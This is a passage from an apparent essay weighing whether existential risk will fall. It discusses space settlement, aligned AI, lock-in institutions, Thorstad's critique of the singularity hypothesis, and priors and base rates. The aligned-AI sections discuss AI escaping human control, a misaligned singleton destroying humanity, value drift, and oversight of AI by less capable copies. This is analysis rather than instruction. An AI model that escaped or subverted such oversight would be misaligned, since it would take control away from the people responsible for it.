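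Rules about weapons and asteroid mining might therefore matter more than the number of settlements. *Security Among The Stars*, an appraisal by Chris on the forum, argues that settlement can make humanity much safer at a manageable cost "if done right", and that people concerned about existential risk should influence it early. This is a reason to shape settlement if it happens, but the pessimist cannot use it as a forecast that risk will fall.

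### When could a settlement survive alone?

A settlement would protect humanity against the loss of Earth only if it could survive without supplies from Earth. Its people would need to produce their own food, air, medicine, computer chips and spare parts, and raise enough children to replace themselves.

Cheaper rockets have made space settlement somewhat more realistic. Gottlieb reports that the Space Shuttle cost $54,500 for each kilogram it carried to low Earth orbit, and that SpaceX's Falcon 9 cut launch costs by a factor of 20. SpaceX's target for its much larger Starship is $10 per kilogram, though it has not come close to that price. Gottlieb warns that the money for settlement might reduce existential risk more if spent on something else. But he adds, following Ord, that settlement is exciting enough to attract money that would never have gone to other safety projects.

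Musk estimated in 2017 that a self-sustaining city of a million people on Mars would take 40 to 100 years to build after the first ships left. Gottlieb cites a 2019 study by Kevin Cannon and Daniel Britt and treats a century as the minimum time to build a colony that could feed a million people. Making medicine and computer chips locally could take longer, since both depend on many specialized industries.

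Recent plans have slipped. In 2025, SpaceX lost the upper stage of Starship on three test flights in a row, then completed two successful ones. That May, Musk gave about even odds of sending an uncrewed Starship to Mars in late 2026. In February 2026, he said that SpaceX had shifted its focus to a city on the Moon, which he thought might take less than ten years, compared with more than twenty for Mars. Musk has a record of missing his own dates, and even a city that can grow might not survive the loss of Earth.

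There is little biological evidence that people could settle space. In 1991, eight people began a two-year stay in Biosphere 2, a sealed complex in Arizona. The share of oxygen in the air fell from about 21% to 14.5%, and the managers had to pump in more. Astronauts on the International Space Station recover about 98% of their water but still depend on food from Earth. No child has been born in space, and nobody knows whether children could develop normally in Martian gravity, which is 38% as strong as Earth's. Settlement may still be possible, but it requires several things that people have not yet tested.

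Refuges on Earth could provide some of the same protection much sooner. An underground shelter or an isolated base in Antarctica has normal gravity, and its occupants can breathe the air outside after many kinds of disaster. Ćirković agrees that refuges and food stores could help humanity survive longer, though he thinks some of these measures would work better in space. He also notes that people have not seriously colonized Antarctica, which is far easier to live in than Mars.

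Even quick settlement would do little to support the astronomical value thesis while people stayed in the solar system. Suppose that Mars became self-sufficient within two centuries and removed all the existential risk from nature, environmental damage, nuclear war and pandemics, lowering total risk from 20% to about 15% per century. In Thorstad's model, a 10% cut in this century's risk would then be worth about 0.13v, compared with 0.1v if nobody settled Mars. Settlements around other stars might eventually lower risk to 0.01% per century, but if that took twenty centuries, the same cut would be worth only 3v.

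## Aligned artificial intelligence

Many longtermists think AI gives the strongest reason to expect existential risk to fall. Thorstad's 2022 working paper and 2023 article address this argument only in a footnote. A commenter on Harris's Effective Altruism Forum summary of the article complained that Thorstad had attacked a straw man, since most people who believe in the time of perils do so because of AI. Another commenter defended him, saying that one paper can't debunk everything and that he had answered the arguments most common in academic journals, but eventually agreed that AI deserved more than a footnote.

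In one version of the argument, AI is a danger that humanity faces only once. In the other, AI systems that act as people intend also protect humanity from its other dangers.

### A danger that comes only once

Rendall makes the first version of the argument in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a follow-up to his post on space settlement. Economists often allow for extinction by discounting the future at a fixed annual rate. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, used 0.1% a year. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of lasting a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. Rendall finds the first figure plausible. He thinks the second is far too low, because using a fixed rate means treating every danger as a state risk. He regards superintelligent AI as a transition risk, which does not exist if nobody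 can ever build such a system.

Even if the danger from AI ends with this century, Ord's estimates for the other risks still add up to about 9%. At a constant 9% risk per century, the future is worth about 10v, compared with 4v at 20%. A 10% cut in this century's risk would then be worth 0.22v, which is about twice its value in the Simple Model but still far from astronomical.

The danger from AI may also recur. Rendall concedes that some risk could persist unless a benign superintelligence gains a permanent advantage over all its competitors. A software engineer who commented on Harris's summary doubted that anyone would solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The engineer expected people to contain AI with layers of safeguards instead. Those layers could all fail together, so every century would bring a new chance of AI escaping human control.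 Even if the first builders of superintelligence are careful, later ones may not be, so the risk could recur unless something stops the careless ones.

### Protection from everything else

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that it would be better to build superintelligence before other dangerous technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology. A superintelligence could help people handle those technologies, which would do little to make superintelligence safer. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, humanity may have to survive only that transition without a superintelligence's help.

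For aligned AI to end the time of perils, people must build and align systems that can block pandemics, wars and hostile AI. Those systems, or the people who control them, must then keep that power, and their goals must stay the same for as long as civilization is to last, perhaps millions of years. Rendall claims only that this is likely enough to matter.

An aligned AI that only partly reduced existential risk would add surprisingly little value. One commenter on Harris's summary pointed out that permanently halving a 20% risk per century would raise the value of the future only from 4v to 9v. Another replied that a 10% risk in every century forever would be strange, because a technologically mature civilization could build defenses against known threats. A lasting danger would have to be one that nobody can defend against, or one that takes more resources to prevent than the inhabitants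 of any single star system would commit. The second commenter guessed that there was a 20% chance that such a threat exists. If that is right, good defenses are probably possible, but someone would still have to build and maintain them.

Bostrom expected one project to end up in charge. He thought AI would probably go from roughly human-level intelligence to superintelligence in anywhere from minutes to a few years, which could put the leading project far enough ahead of its rivals to form a singleton. A singleton with the right goals could make humanity safe. Bostrom's best-known warning, that one with the wrong goals could destroy humanity, uses the same reasoning.

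Countries might also get this protection by agreement. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman suggest in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems around a compromise, then give those systems the military power to enforce it. No group would have to trust the others' future leaders. The AI police in Shulman's list of reasons for optimism could work this way.

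Better inspectors would not make every government want a treaty. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it expected the authority to favor the West and partly because it wanted its own bomb. Jointly built AI inspectors might have eased the worry about bias, but the Soviet Union would still have wanted a bomb.

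### How fast can AI improve itself?

Bostrom's singleton depends on the leading system pulling far ahead of the others. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives reasons to doubt this. According to that hypothesis, AI systems that can improve themselves will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful quantity and that AI may approach the human level, but he disputes the hypothesis's claims about growth.

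In Bostrom's model, intelligence I grows at the rate

dI/dt = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. If optimization power grows in proportion to intelligence (I) and recalcitrance stays constant, dI/dt is proportional to I and growth is exponential. To get an explosion, Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Then dI/dt is proportional to I², and intelligence approaches infinity within a finite time, 18 months in his example.

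Bostrom defends this assumption by imagining a system that doubles in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which he considers broadly in line with the history of computing. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18 as improvements became harder to make, so companies had to put in far more labor and capital to keep up the pace.

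The philosopher David Chalmers defends the hypothesis differently, claiming that more intelligent designers always produce proportionally better systems. In his view, the computing pioneer Alan Turing had only a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person, but Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it provides little evidence about the hundredth round of self-improvement.

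Thorstad expects progress in AI to slow down for the same reasons as progress elsewhere. In the United States, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. A single slow step can also limit progress. If engineers make nine-tenths of an algorithm almost instantaneous but cannot speed up the rest, the whole algorithm becomes only about ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power plants, which take time to build.

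He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and several other tasks, exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear gains in performance.

This argument is weaker than the others because it depends on the choice of units. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so gaining 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore exponential growth in those odds. Self-improvement depends on how much each better AI speeds up the research that produces the next one, and that speedup is the same whatever units are used to measure intelligence.

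In an October 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad described the usual responses to his paper. Some people say they only ever meant that AI will keep improving until it reaches the human level, without accelerating or leaving people far behind, which he considers an entirely different claim. Others have some sympathy with his argument and think many reasons to worry about AI do not depend on an intelligence explosion. He also mentioned growth models from the research group Epoch AI and the funder Open Philanthropy whose conclusions differ from his.

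Growth models are the most direct reply, because they can include diminishing returns and still produce an acceleration. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. In their basic model, progress in efficiency speeds up by itself, without more researchers or chips, if

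a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage by which new improvements speed up when algorithms are already 1% more efficient, b is the percentage by which they speed up when AI is 1% more capable, and c is the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when algorithms are 1% more efficient. In industries from farming to semiconductors, a is well below 1, which fits Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find. But if AI contributes enough to research, b × c can make up the difference between a and 1. A shortage of chips, data or human judgment could later reduce b or c and end the acceleration.

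As of late 2026, this feedback seems too weak to sustain an acceleration, but it is getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of how capable AI models are, raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, but do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their data are poor because AI companies publish almost nothing about how they divide their research spending, and the productivity figures are mostly self-reported. Those figures range from a gain of 1.4 to 2 times in one survey of technical workers to about 4 times at the AI company Anthropic. AI could also become much better at optimizing algorithms without improving as quickly at other work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*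 (October 2026) also warns that a feedback loop need not lead to runaway growth.

The time of perils hypothesis does not depend on runaway growth. Thorstad notes that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. That is far too slow for a singularity, but it might be fast enough to end the time of perils. If risk stayed at 20% per century for four centuries and AI then lowered it to 0.01%, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth about 102v. Thorstad could reply that even 2% growth may not last that long, but this is a much smaller disagreement than the one about an intelligence explosion.

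Slow growth would make a singleton less likely because, as Thorstad points out, it would give other projects time to compete and people time to react. He makes this point about dangerous AI, but it applies equally to benevolent AI. Slow growth is also a problem for pessimists, because anyone who rejects the singularity hypothesis has less reason to accept Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI. A treaty would not require one project to be far ahead, but rivals with powerful AI would have to agree to it.

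William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. New weapons and new ways to seize power might arrive in quick succession. They think people cannot leave all of these problems for later, better AI to solve, because some may arrive before that AI does.

### Making the protection last

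Because the time of perils hypothesis is conditional on survival, its alignment step is easier to defend than it looks. If misaligned superintelligence would destroy humanity, the survivors must have aligned their AI, contained it or never built it. Someone can therefore expect alignment to fail and still think that risk will be low if it succeeds. But survivors who only contained their AI would still be in danger from it, and survivors who never built it would still face the 9% risk from other sources.

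Even aligned AI would have to keep people safe for a very long time. Holden Karnofsky, who argued in a series of posts that ours could be the most important century in history, considered this one of the weakest points in his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes, he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it, though *AGI and Lock-in* later provided one.

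Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not assume superintelligence, so most of their argument holds even if Thorstad is right about the singularity. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by AGI and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue almost any goals for at least millions of years. They claim only that this is feasible, and say much less about whether people will do it. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore answers the objection that nothing could last that long, but does not show that risk will fall.

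They also think this task requires an easier kind of alignment. Human-level systems would be enough, and their goals would only have to be close to what people intended. A dominant institution could ban less careful competitors and then take as long as it needed to study and test its own systems. However, it would have to become dominant before someone else deployed a misaligned system.

Human governments have usually fallen for reasons that AI could remove. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Other governments fall when leaders die and their successors want different things, or when soldiers refuse to put down a revolt. A world institution would have no foreign enemies on Earth, and well-aligned AI soldiers would not age or change sides. Ending aging might make only a small difference, though. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Sandberg that found the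 average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without aging.

Computers can also preserve goals far more accurately than people can. Suppose an institution keeps several copies of its goals and regularly repairs damaged ones to match the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of damage between repairs, the chance that the majority is wrong at any given repair is about 0.03% with three copies and about one in 2 billion with eleven. As with space settlements, this protection depends on the copies failing independently. Keeping them in different countries protects against an earthquake, but not against a mistake in the original goals, which every copy would contain.

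AI systems could drift away from their goals as they learn, even if those goals were stored perfectly. An instruction to protect human freedom, for example, would need to be reinterpreted if people could copy their minds into computers. A system that had spent centuries thinking about such questions might reach conclusions its designers would have hated. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest restarting unchanged copies of the original system to judge hard cases, and using less experienced copies to supervise the others. These methods seem useful, but a supervisor that knows much less than the system it checks may miss a subtle change.

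They are less confident about alignment and drift than about storage and defense against outsiders. They are especially confident that a civilization could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop technological progress and even new philosophical thinking if either threatened its goals. Stopping technological progress would also prevent dangers from new inventions. But Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so the most dependable way to keep a civilization stable might also destroy most of its potential.

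An institution could also survive a disaster without saving people. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that pandemics would not threaten an AI civilization, because AI has no biological body to infect. If an asteroid threw up enough dust to block the Sun, AI could run on nuclear power. People would still get sick and need food. They would be safe only if the institution aimed to protect them and was good at it.

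Even a very durable institution might not last long enough. Suppose AI lowers existential risk to 0.01% per century, but each century there is a 1% chance that the institution loses control and risk returns to 20% forever. The institution would last about 10,000 years on average, far longer than any government so far. Yet the safe future would be worth only about 103v, compared with 9,999v if the protection never failed. If the safe period begins after two perilous centuries, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth 1.7v instead of 160v.

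### Rivals on Earth and in space

To stay in control, an institution would have to stop anyone else from building weapons that could destroy or overpower it. *AGI and Lock-in* considers the extreme case of assigning one AI to watch each person all the time. By one estimate, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour in 2022. Watching eight billion people would then cost about $700 trillion a year, around six times the world's economic output. If the price fell a thousandfold, the cost would be less than 1% of output. That would take about 12 to 40 years at past rates of decline, which ranged from 300-fold to 6-fold per decade.

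Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think much less surveillance would probably be enough. An institution might need to monitor only dangerous weapons, attempts to build a rival power and unauthorized space travel. It might also have to ban AI more capable than its own, since its systems could struggle to understand what a smarter one was doing. They are uncertain about computer security, because a successful attack on a very centralized system could cause trouble everywhere at once. The singleton could then be a common cause of failure that makes many backups useless.

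Distant settlements would be harder to control. If independent groups left in different directions before a singleton existed, it might never catch up with them or govern them all. Settlement and a singleton are therefore partly competing routes to safety. Early settlement creates backups but may make unified protection impossible, while a singleton trying to stay in control has a reason to keep people from leaving.

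An existing institution could send out its own settlers with AI systems that shared its goals. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that distance need not then cause conflict, because every settlement could carry the same stored values and the same rules for resolving disagreements. This answers part of Torres's worry that settlers would grow apart and fight. It doesn't apply to groups that had already left, or to alien civilizations, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the most likely threat to an otherwise secure institution.

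### Bad values and tyranny

The technology that preserves good goals would preserve bad ones equally well. *What is lock-in* reports that Riedel counts values as locked in once an AI singleton holds them and does not change them. This definition does not require the values to be good. A dictator today needs soldiers, police and officials willing to obey, but a dictator with aligned AI might need nobody. The first people to gain control could make their own prejudices permanent, even if they meant well.

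This is a strong objection to building such an institution, but a weaker one to the time of perils hypothesis. In Thorstad's models, a permanent tyranny already counts as extinction, so it is one more danger that humanity must survive to reach safety. If half the institutions that could make humanity safe were tyrannies, a cut in risk worth 160v would still be worth about 80v. The loss would be greater if some tyrannies were worse than extinction, which the models do not allow for. If good and bad futures were equally likely, and the bad ones were as bad as the good ones were good, reaching a stable future would have no expected value.

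Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except those that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. People could then correct mistakes, but voters could also abolish the protection. One compromise is to make only a few rules permanent. Many groups agree that nobody should ever use a weapon that could end civilization, so AI could enforce that ban and leave other decisions to people.

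Enforcing even one such rule might require AI to watch everyone who could break it. People might accept this if the AI reported only violations of that rule and kept everything else private. They would need a reliable way to check that it was doing so and that nobody could secretly give it new orders.

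## Base rates and the burden of proof

None of these causes is certain to reduce existential risk, so how confident anyone should be in a fall depends partly on how likely it seemed before anyone proposed a cause. Philosophers call this starting probability a prior. A fairly good argument about AI could make the time of perils hypothesis probable if its prior were one in ten, but would still leave it very improbable if its prior were one in a billion.

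### Why Thorstad starts from disbelief

In the forum discussion of his working paper, Thorstad described the hypothesis as a claim about how a quantity changes over time. On this hypothesis, existential risk was moderate for a while, has recently risen and is still rising, but will soon drop to a barely noticeable level and stay there forever. He wrote that few quantities in nature follow such a path. He thought that people who heard only this description, with no reason to expect the drop, would give it less than one chance in a million, and perhaps less than one in a billion. Anyone who assigns a much higher probability must base it on an argument for the drop.

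Giving such numbers requires enormous confidence. When Thorstad used one in 100,000 as an example of a credence someone might have, another participant offered him a bet. Thorstad would pay $2,000 if, within ten years, he came to think the hypothesis more likely than not, and receive $1 otherwise. Someone who gave it one chance in 100,000 should find those terms attractive. A third participant objected that Thorstad might change his mind for cultural reasons, which would be little evidence about whether his original estimate was sound.

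Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, sets out the case more fully. He divides the strong version of the hypothesis into four claims:

- Risk this century is startlingly high, for example 10–20%.
- It will drop quickly within a few centuries.
- It will drop by four or five orders of magnitude, which means 10,000 to 100,000 times.
- It will then stay low, without exception, for something like a million or a billion years.

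Thorstad does not find it obvious that all four together should be given a probability near 1%, or even near one in 100,000. People can make up countless stories about the far future, and since incompatible stories cannot all be true, most must have tiny probabilities. His example is a future in which everyone spends their days tied up and listening to Christmas carols, which he would readily give less than one chance in 10^100.

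The point about incompatible stories is correct, but counting stories cannot show how to divide the probability between "risk falls a long way and stays low" and "risk stays high", because each covers a vast number of detailed futures. A detailed future can be very unlikely even if the broader outcome it belongs to is likely. For example, the chance that tomorrow's noon temperature in London will be exactly 14.37°C is tiny, even though the chance that it will be between 10°C and 20°C may be large.

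The four claims are also not equally in dispute, since pessimists already accept that risk is high now. For the other three to have a joint probability of one in a million, each would need a probability of about 1% given the claims before it. For one in a billion, each would need about 0.1%. Those probabilities seem too low for at least some of the claims. Anything powerful enough to reduce risk 10,000-fold would probably be hard to reverse, so if risk falls that far, it is more likely to stay low. Low risk for a billion years without exception may well be very improbable, but the best case in Thorstad's table requires much less. At a risk of 0.01% per century, humanity lasts about a million years on average.

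The scale people use to measure risk also affects how surprising a large drop is. Suppose someone knows only that per-century risk a thousand years from now will be between zero and 20%. If they treat every equal slice of that range as equally likely, the chance that risk will be below 0.01% is one in 2,000. If they instead treat every tenfold reduction between 20% and 0.0001% as equally likely, the chance is about 38%. One forum participant suspected that this choice of scale explained part of the disagreement. Someone who knows only the range cannot tell which scale is right, but neither gives a probability close to one in a million.

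It is also not so rare for something to rise and then fall to almost nothing. Nobody tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere before 1945. Governments carried out more than a hundred such tests in 1962 and have carried out none since 1980. Smallpox killed hundreds of thousands of people a year in Europe in the mid-eighteenth century, and it has killed nobody since 1978.

In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert similarly noted to Thorstad that a prediction in 1750 that people would eradicate smallpox and go to the Moon would have sounded extraordinary and had little evidence to support it, yet it would have been correct. Thorstad answered that implausible things happen every day, but people are bad at telling the few true predictions of this kind from the many false ones.

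These examples do not give the hypothesis a high prior either. It is just as easy to pick a quantity that rose, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which has risen for two centuries and would stay high for thousands of years even if emissions stopped. The falls are also recent, and no steep decline in human history has yet lasted a million years. Atmospheric testing has been at zero for 46 years, and a government could resume it next year.

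### Does more technology mean more danger?

Thorstad argues that more powerful technology should bring more danger, which makes a fall in risk look even less likely. He told Pierson and Gibert that longtermists explain today's danger by pointing to a graph of technology rising almost hyperbolically. Their claim then requires risk to fall sharply while technology keeps rising.

The argument assumes that risk generally increases with technology, but the record does not show such a pattern. Between the invention of farming and the early twentieth century, technology improved enormously, and as far as anyone can tell, existential risk hardly changed. A few inventions then raised it within decades, but that single rise is weak evidence for a general pattern.

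Some things have also become much safer as they became more powerful. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and a colleague calculated in 2024 that an airline passenger's chance of dying on a flight fell fortyfold, from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. A forum participant argued that engineers often reduce failure rates by more than pessimists require, and that civilization should be harder to break than an airplane, especially when people are trying to protect it.

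The comparison with airplanes has limits, though. Airlines became safe largely by investigating crashes, but no one would be left to investigate human extinction. Also, most airplane failures are accidents, while someone could release an engineered pathogen on purpose. So Thorstad's argument is a reason to expect new dangers to keep appearing, but it does not show that people will fail to control them.

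### A step change or a passing danger

The forum participant who argued that a lack of good arguments could not push the hypothesis below 10% began by laying out four possibilities. The evidence for high risk today may be misleading. Risk may always have been high, and humanity has been lucky. Risk may have jumped from a low level and will stay high from now on, which the participant called a step change. Or it may have jumped and will come back down, which is the time of perils hypothesis in outline.

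Pessimists think risk really is high, so they cannot accept that the evidence for it is misleading. It is also almost impossible to believe that risk has always been high, because at 20% per century humanity would have had only about one chance in 70,000 of surviving the fifty centuries since people invented writing. The remaining possibilities are that risk has risen to a lasting higher level or that the danger is temporary.

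The participant saw no reason to treat either a passing danger or a step change as the default. Most of what is surprising about a passing danger is the jump from low risk to high risk, and a step change involves the same jump. To test this intuition, the participant imagined someone who is frozen and wakes up in the 41st century, and asked whether that person, knowing nothing about the new world, would expect it to be as dangerous as the 21st century. The example is slightly unfair because the person could wake up only if humanity had survived, which is itself some evidence of lower risk.

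A critic in the same discussion disagreed on two grounds. One was that the astronomical value thesis requires a passing danger in which risk falls soon and to a very low level. A danger that lasted fifty centuries, or fell only to 2%, would count as passing but would not support the thesis. The kind of danger it requires could therefore be much less than a tenth as likely as all the alternatives combined.

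The critic's other ground was that several natural assumptions about how risk changes over time favor lasting danger:

- If risk follows a steady trend, it has been rising and will continue to rise.
- If it changes through rare, sudden jumps, another jump soon after the last one is unlikely, so risk will probably stay where it is.
- If it swings regularly between high and low, the long safe period in the past suggests that each swing takes a very long time, so the dangerous phase will be long too.

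In reply, the participant admitted forgetting about regular swings and called this "a pretty large mistake". The participant still did not think that priors alone could justify extreme confidence, but now thought they might justify "1-3 9s", meaning 90% to 99.9% confidence that the hypothesis is false.

A rough calculation supports that range, even if jumps are rare. Humanity has existed for about 2,000 centuries and has seen one large jump in existential risk. If the chance of a jump back down is therefore one in 2,000 per century, and extinction risk is 20% per century, the chance that the jump comes before extinction is about one in 500. Counting only the hundred or so centuries since farming began, because change has been faster since then, raises the chance to about 4%. Both numbers are low, but they are thousands of times higher than one in a million. The calculation also assumes that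 jumps down are as likely as jumps up, which is doubtful because it is hard to forget how to make a weapon.

The critic did not defend a tiny prior either, and would have been surprised if a careful version of this reasoning gave an overwhelmingly low probability to a short, sharp period of high risk. Technology probably has an upper limit, so even a risk that wandered at random would eventually settle down. The critic also doubted that the exercise was very useful, because technology drives the risk and nobody can forecast the risk well without considering what the technology does. That doubt seems right, because a list of possible curves can rule out extreme confidence, but choosing between the curves requires evidence about pathogens, wealth and AI that priors leave out.

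### What survival so far can show

Another way to estimate a risk is to count how often similar cases ended badly. Statisticians call the similar cases a reference class and the frequency of bad outcomes among them a base rate. The best-known attempt to do this for human extinction is *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and the biologist Michael Bonsall. They calculated how likely humanity would have been to last 200,000 years at different levels of natural risk. At a risk of one in 14,000 per year, the chance would have been less than one in a million. At one in 87,000, it would have been about one in ten.

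Natural extinction risk is almost certainly below 0.7% per century and probably below about 0.1%. Counting from the start of the genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species and is about two million years old, lowers the probable limit to about 0.01%. Survivors always see a record of survival, however dangerous their past was, but Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall argue that this bias is unlikely to change their limits. The limits also agree with how long mammal species typically last and how often known disasters, such as large asteroid impacts, occur.

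By this record, past risk was already very low, whereas Thorstad's description of the time of perils has risk dropping from a moderate past level to almost nothing. A fall to 0.01% per century would therefore return humanity to roughly the level of risk it faced for most of its existence. Only a fall well below that level, as a billion-year future requires, would be unprecedented.

However, the record cannot show that risk will return to its old level. Early humans were safe from engineered pathogens because nobody could make them, and that protection is gone. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall say that their limits do not apply to dangers earlier people did not face.

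The record since 1945 is more relevant to those dangers but much too short to show how large they are. Humanity has survived 81 years with nuclear weapons. If existential risk had been 20% per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about 83%, and if it had been 0.1%, the chance would have been 99.9%. Survival therefore favors the optimist's estimate over the pessimist's by a factor of only 1.2. The same method that gave a limit of 0.1% per century for natural risk gives a limit of about 94% for the nuclear age, which rules out almost no estimates. The record for AI systems that can do much without supervision covers only a few years.

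A formula from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much depends on where the count begins. It assumes that people start with no idea how common an event is, so that every possible yearly rate is equally likely. After n years without the event, the chance of seeing it in the next m years is

m/(n + m + 1)

The table applies this formula to existential catastrophe over the next hundred years.

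| Start of the count | Years without a catastrophe | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| The genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 0.005% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 0.05% |
| Farming | 12,000 | 0.8% |
| Nuclear weapons | 81 | 55% |

The estimate in the bottom row is more than 10,000 times the one in the top row, though every row uses the same formula and the same fact, that no catastrophe has happened. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons fundamentally changed the risk will start counting in 1945 and get 55%. But that figure comes mostly from the assumption that every yearly rate was equally likely, so it isn't evidence that the risk is that high.

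### Other species and other dangers

Thorstad also relies on the record of other species, but for a different purpose. He told Pierson and Gibert that many species last for millions of years, so their extinction risk per century is far below 10% or 20%. He also said he could name only one mammal that had died out from a pandemic, a rat on a single island. He was presumably thinking of Maclear's rat, which disappeared from Christmas Island around 1903, after ships brought black rats carrying a parasite.

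Disease looks less dangerous if we consider only mammals than if we include some other animals. A fungus that infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians has contributed to the decline of about 500 species, about 90 of which scientists presume are extinct. People are far more numerous and widespread than most of those species, and can make vaccines and avoid one another. But people can also engineer pathogens, which no other species can do. The record of other species therefore gives a fair idea of how often natural causes drive a species extinct, but little idea of how often a species with laboratories would cause its own extinction.

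Thorstad uses these base rates to argue that risk is low now. This is consistent with his argument about the time of perils, where he grants pessimism only for the sake of argument. But he can't use the base rates to show that high risk would last. If the history of species is a good guide to humanity, risk is low now and will probably stay low. If technology has changed too much for that history to be a good guide, it can't be used to estimate present or future risk.

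The forum participant who defended the view that the danger is temporary looked for examples among dangers that individuals face. A patient's risk of death rises during an infection and then usually returns to normal. When a gunman misses and the intended victim gets away, the danger ends almost at once. After cancer treatment, the risk may fall a lot but never quite return to its original level. The participant could hardly think of anyone who faces a one-in-four chance of death repeatedly over a long period, and doubted that even prisoners on death row or kamikaze pilots did. But the participant also found few cases in which a person's risk fell far below its original level, and took this as a reason to give less weight to predictions of near-perfect safety.

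These examples support the idea that the danger is temporary partly because an immune system clears an infection and restores the body to something close to its previous state. The critic doubted that technology has a normal state to return to. High, lasting risk is also rare among individuals because it kills them quickly, and the same would be true of civilizations.

Human mortality shows how easily a single analogy can mislead. In the United States, a baby's chance of dying in its first year is roughly fifty times as high as a ten-year-old's, so infancy is a short time of perils. But mortality rises soon after age ten, and by 85 the yearly risk is nearly a thousand times as high as at ten. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that a civilization facing 15% or 20% risk in every century is more like someone of at least 85, who has less future to protect.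 Each comparison assumes an answer to whether the danger will pass. Babies' risk falls because they grow stronger, while old people's risk rises as damage builds up. Nobody can tell which of these humanity resembles without knowing what causes its danger and whether that cause will weaken.

### Would a time of perils be too much of a coincidence?

Philosophers have examined a related prior in the debate about whether the present is the hinge of history, an especially influential time. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), MacAskill argues that it probably is not. He asks whether people who want to do good should spend their money now or invest it so that others can do more with it later. He discusses two views on which the present would be the best time to act, the time of perils view and the view that people may soon lock in their values permanently.

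MacAskill first argues from a low prior. If humanity lasts a million centuries, and a person knows only that they live in one of them, the chance that theirs is the most influential is one in a million. He thinks the evidence that the present is special is too weak to overcome that prior. He then argues that people's ability to shape the future has grown as they have gained knowledge and resources, so later generations will probably have more of that ability. This resembles Thorstad's argument about technology and has the same weakness, since a trend can end when its cause does.

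MacAskill also considers two reasons to think the present is unusual: people still live on a single planet, and the economy is growing much faster than it could for most of a long future. He gives these some weight but does not think they are enough.

Ord objected to the prior when MacAskill published an earlier version on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2019. When a range extends indefinitely in one direction, Ord argued, people should give less and less probability to points further along it, instead of choosing an end point and treating every point before it as equally likely. Another reason to expect decisive events early is that extinction or a permanent lock-in of values can happen only once, so an early occurrence rules out a later one. By Laplace's formula, if nothing decisive has happened in the hundred centuries since farming began, the chance of a decisive event in the next century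 is about 1%, which is 10,000 times MacAskill's one in a million.

Even if MacAskill's prior is right, it counts more against pessimism about present risk than against the expected fall. If only two of 10,000 centuries are very dangerous, a randomly chosen century has a one in 5,000 chance of being one of them. This is a reason to doubt that the present is so dangerous, but pessimists believe they already have enough evidence to overcome it. Once someone accepts that risk is high now, the low prior chance of living in such a dangerous century no longer counts against a later fall in the same simple way.

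It may still count in a less obvious way. In *Doomsday rings twice* (2019), philosopher Andreas Mogensen considers the argument that people who believe they live at a crucial time should become more confident that humanity will end soon. It would be an astonishing coincidence for us to be among the most important people ever if trillions of people will live after us, but less surprising if few will. The argument descends from the "doomsday argument" of physicist Brandon Carter and philosopher John Leslie, which starts from how early in human history we live instead of how important we are.

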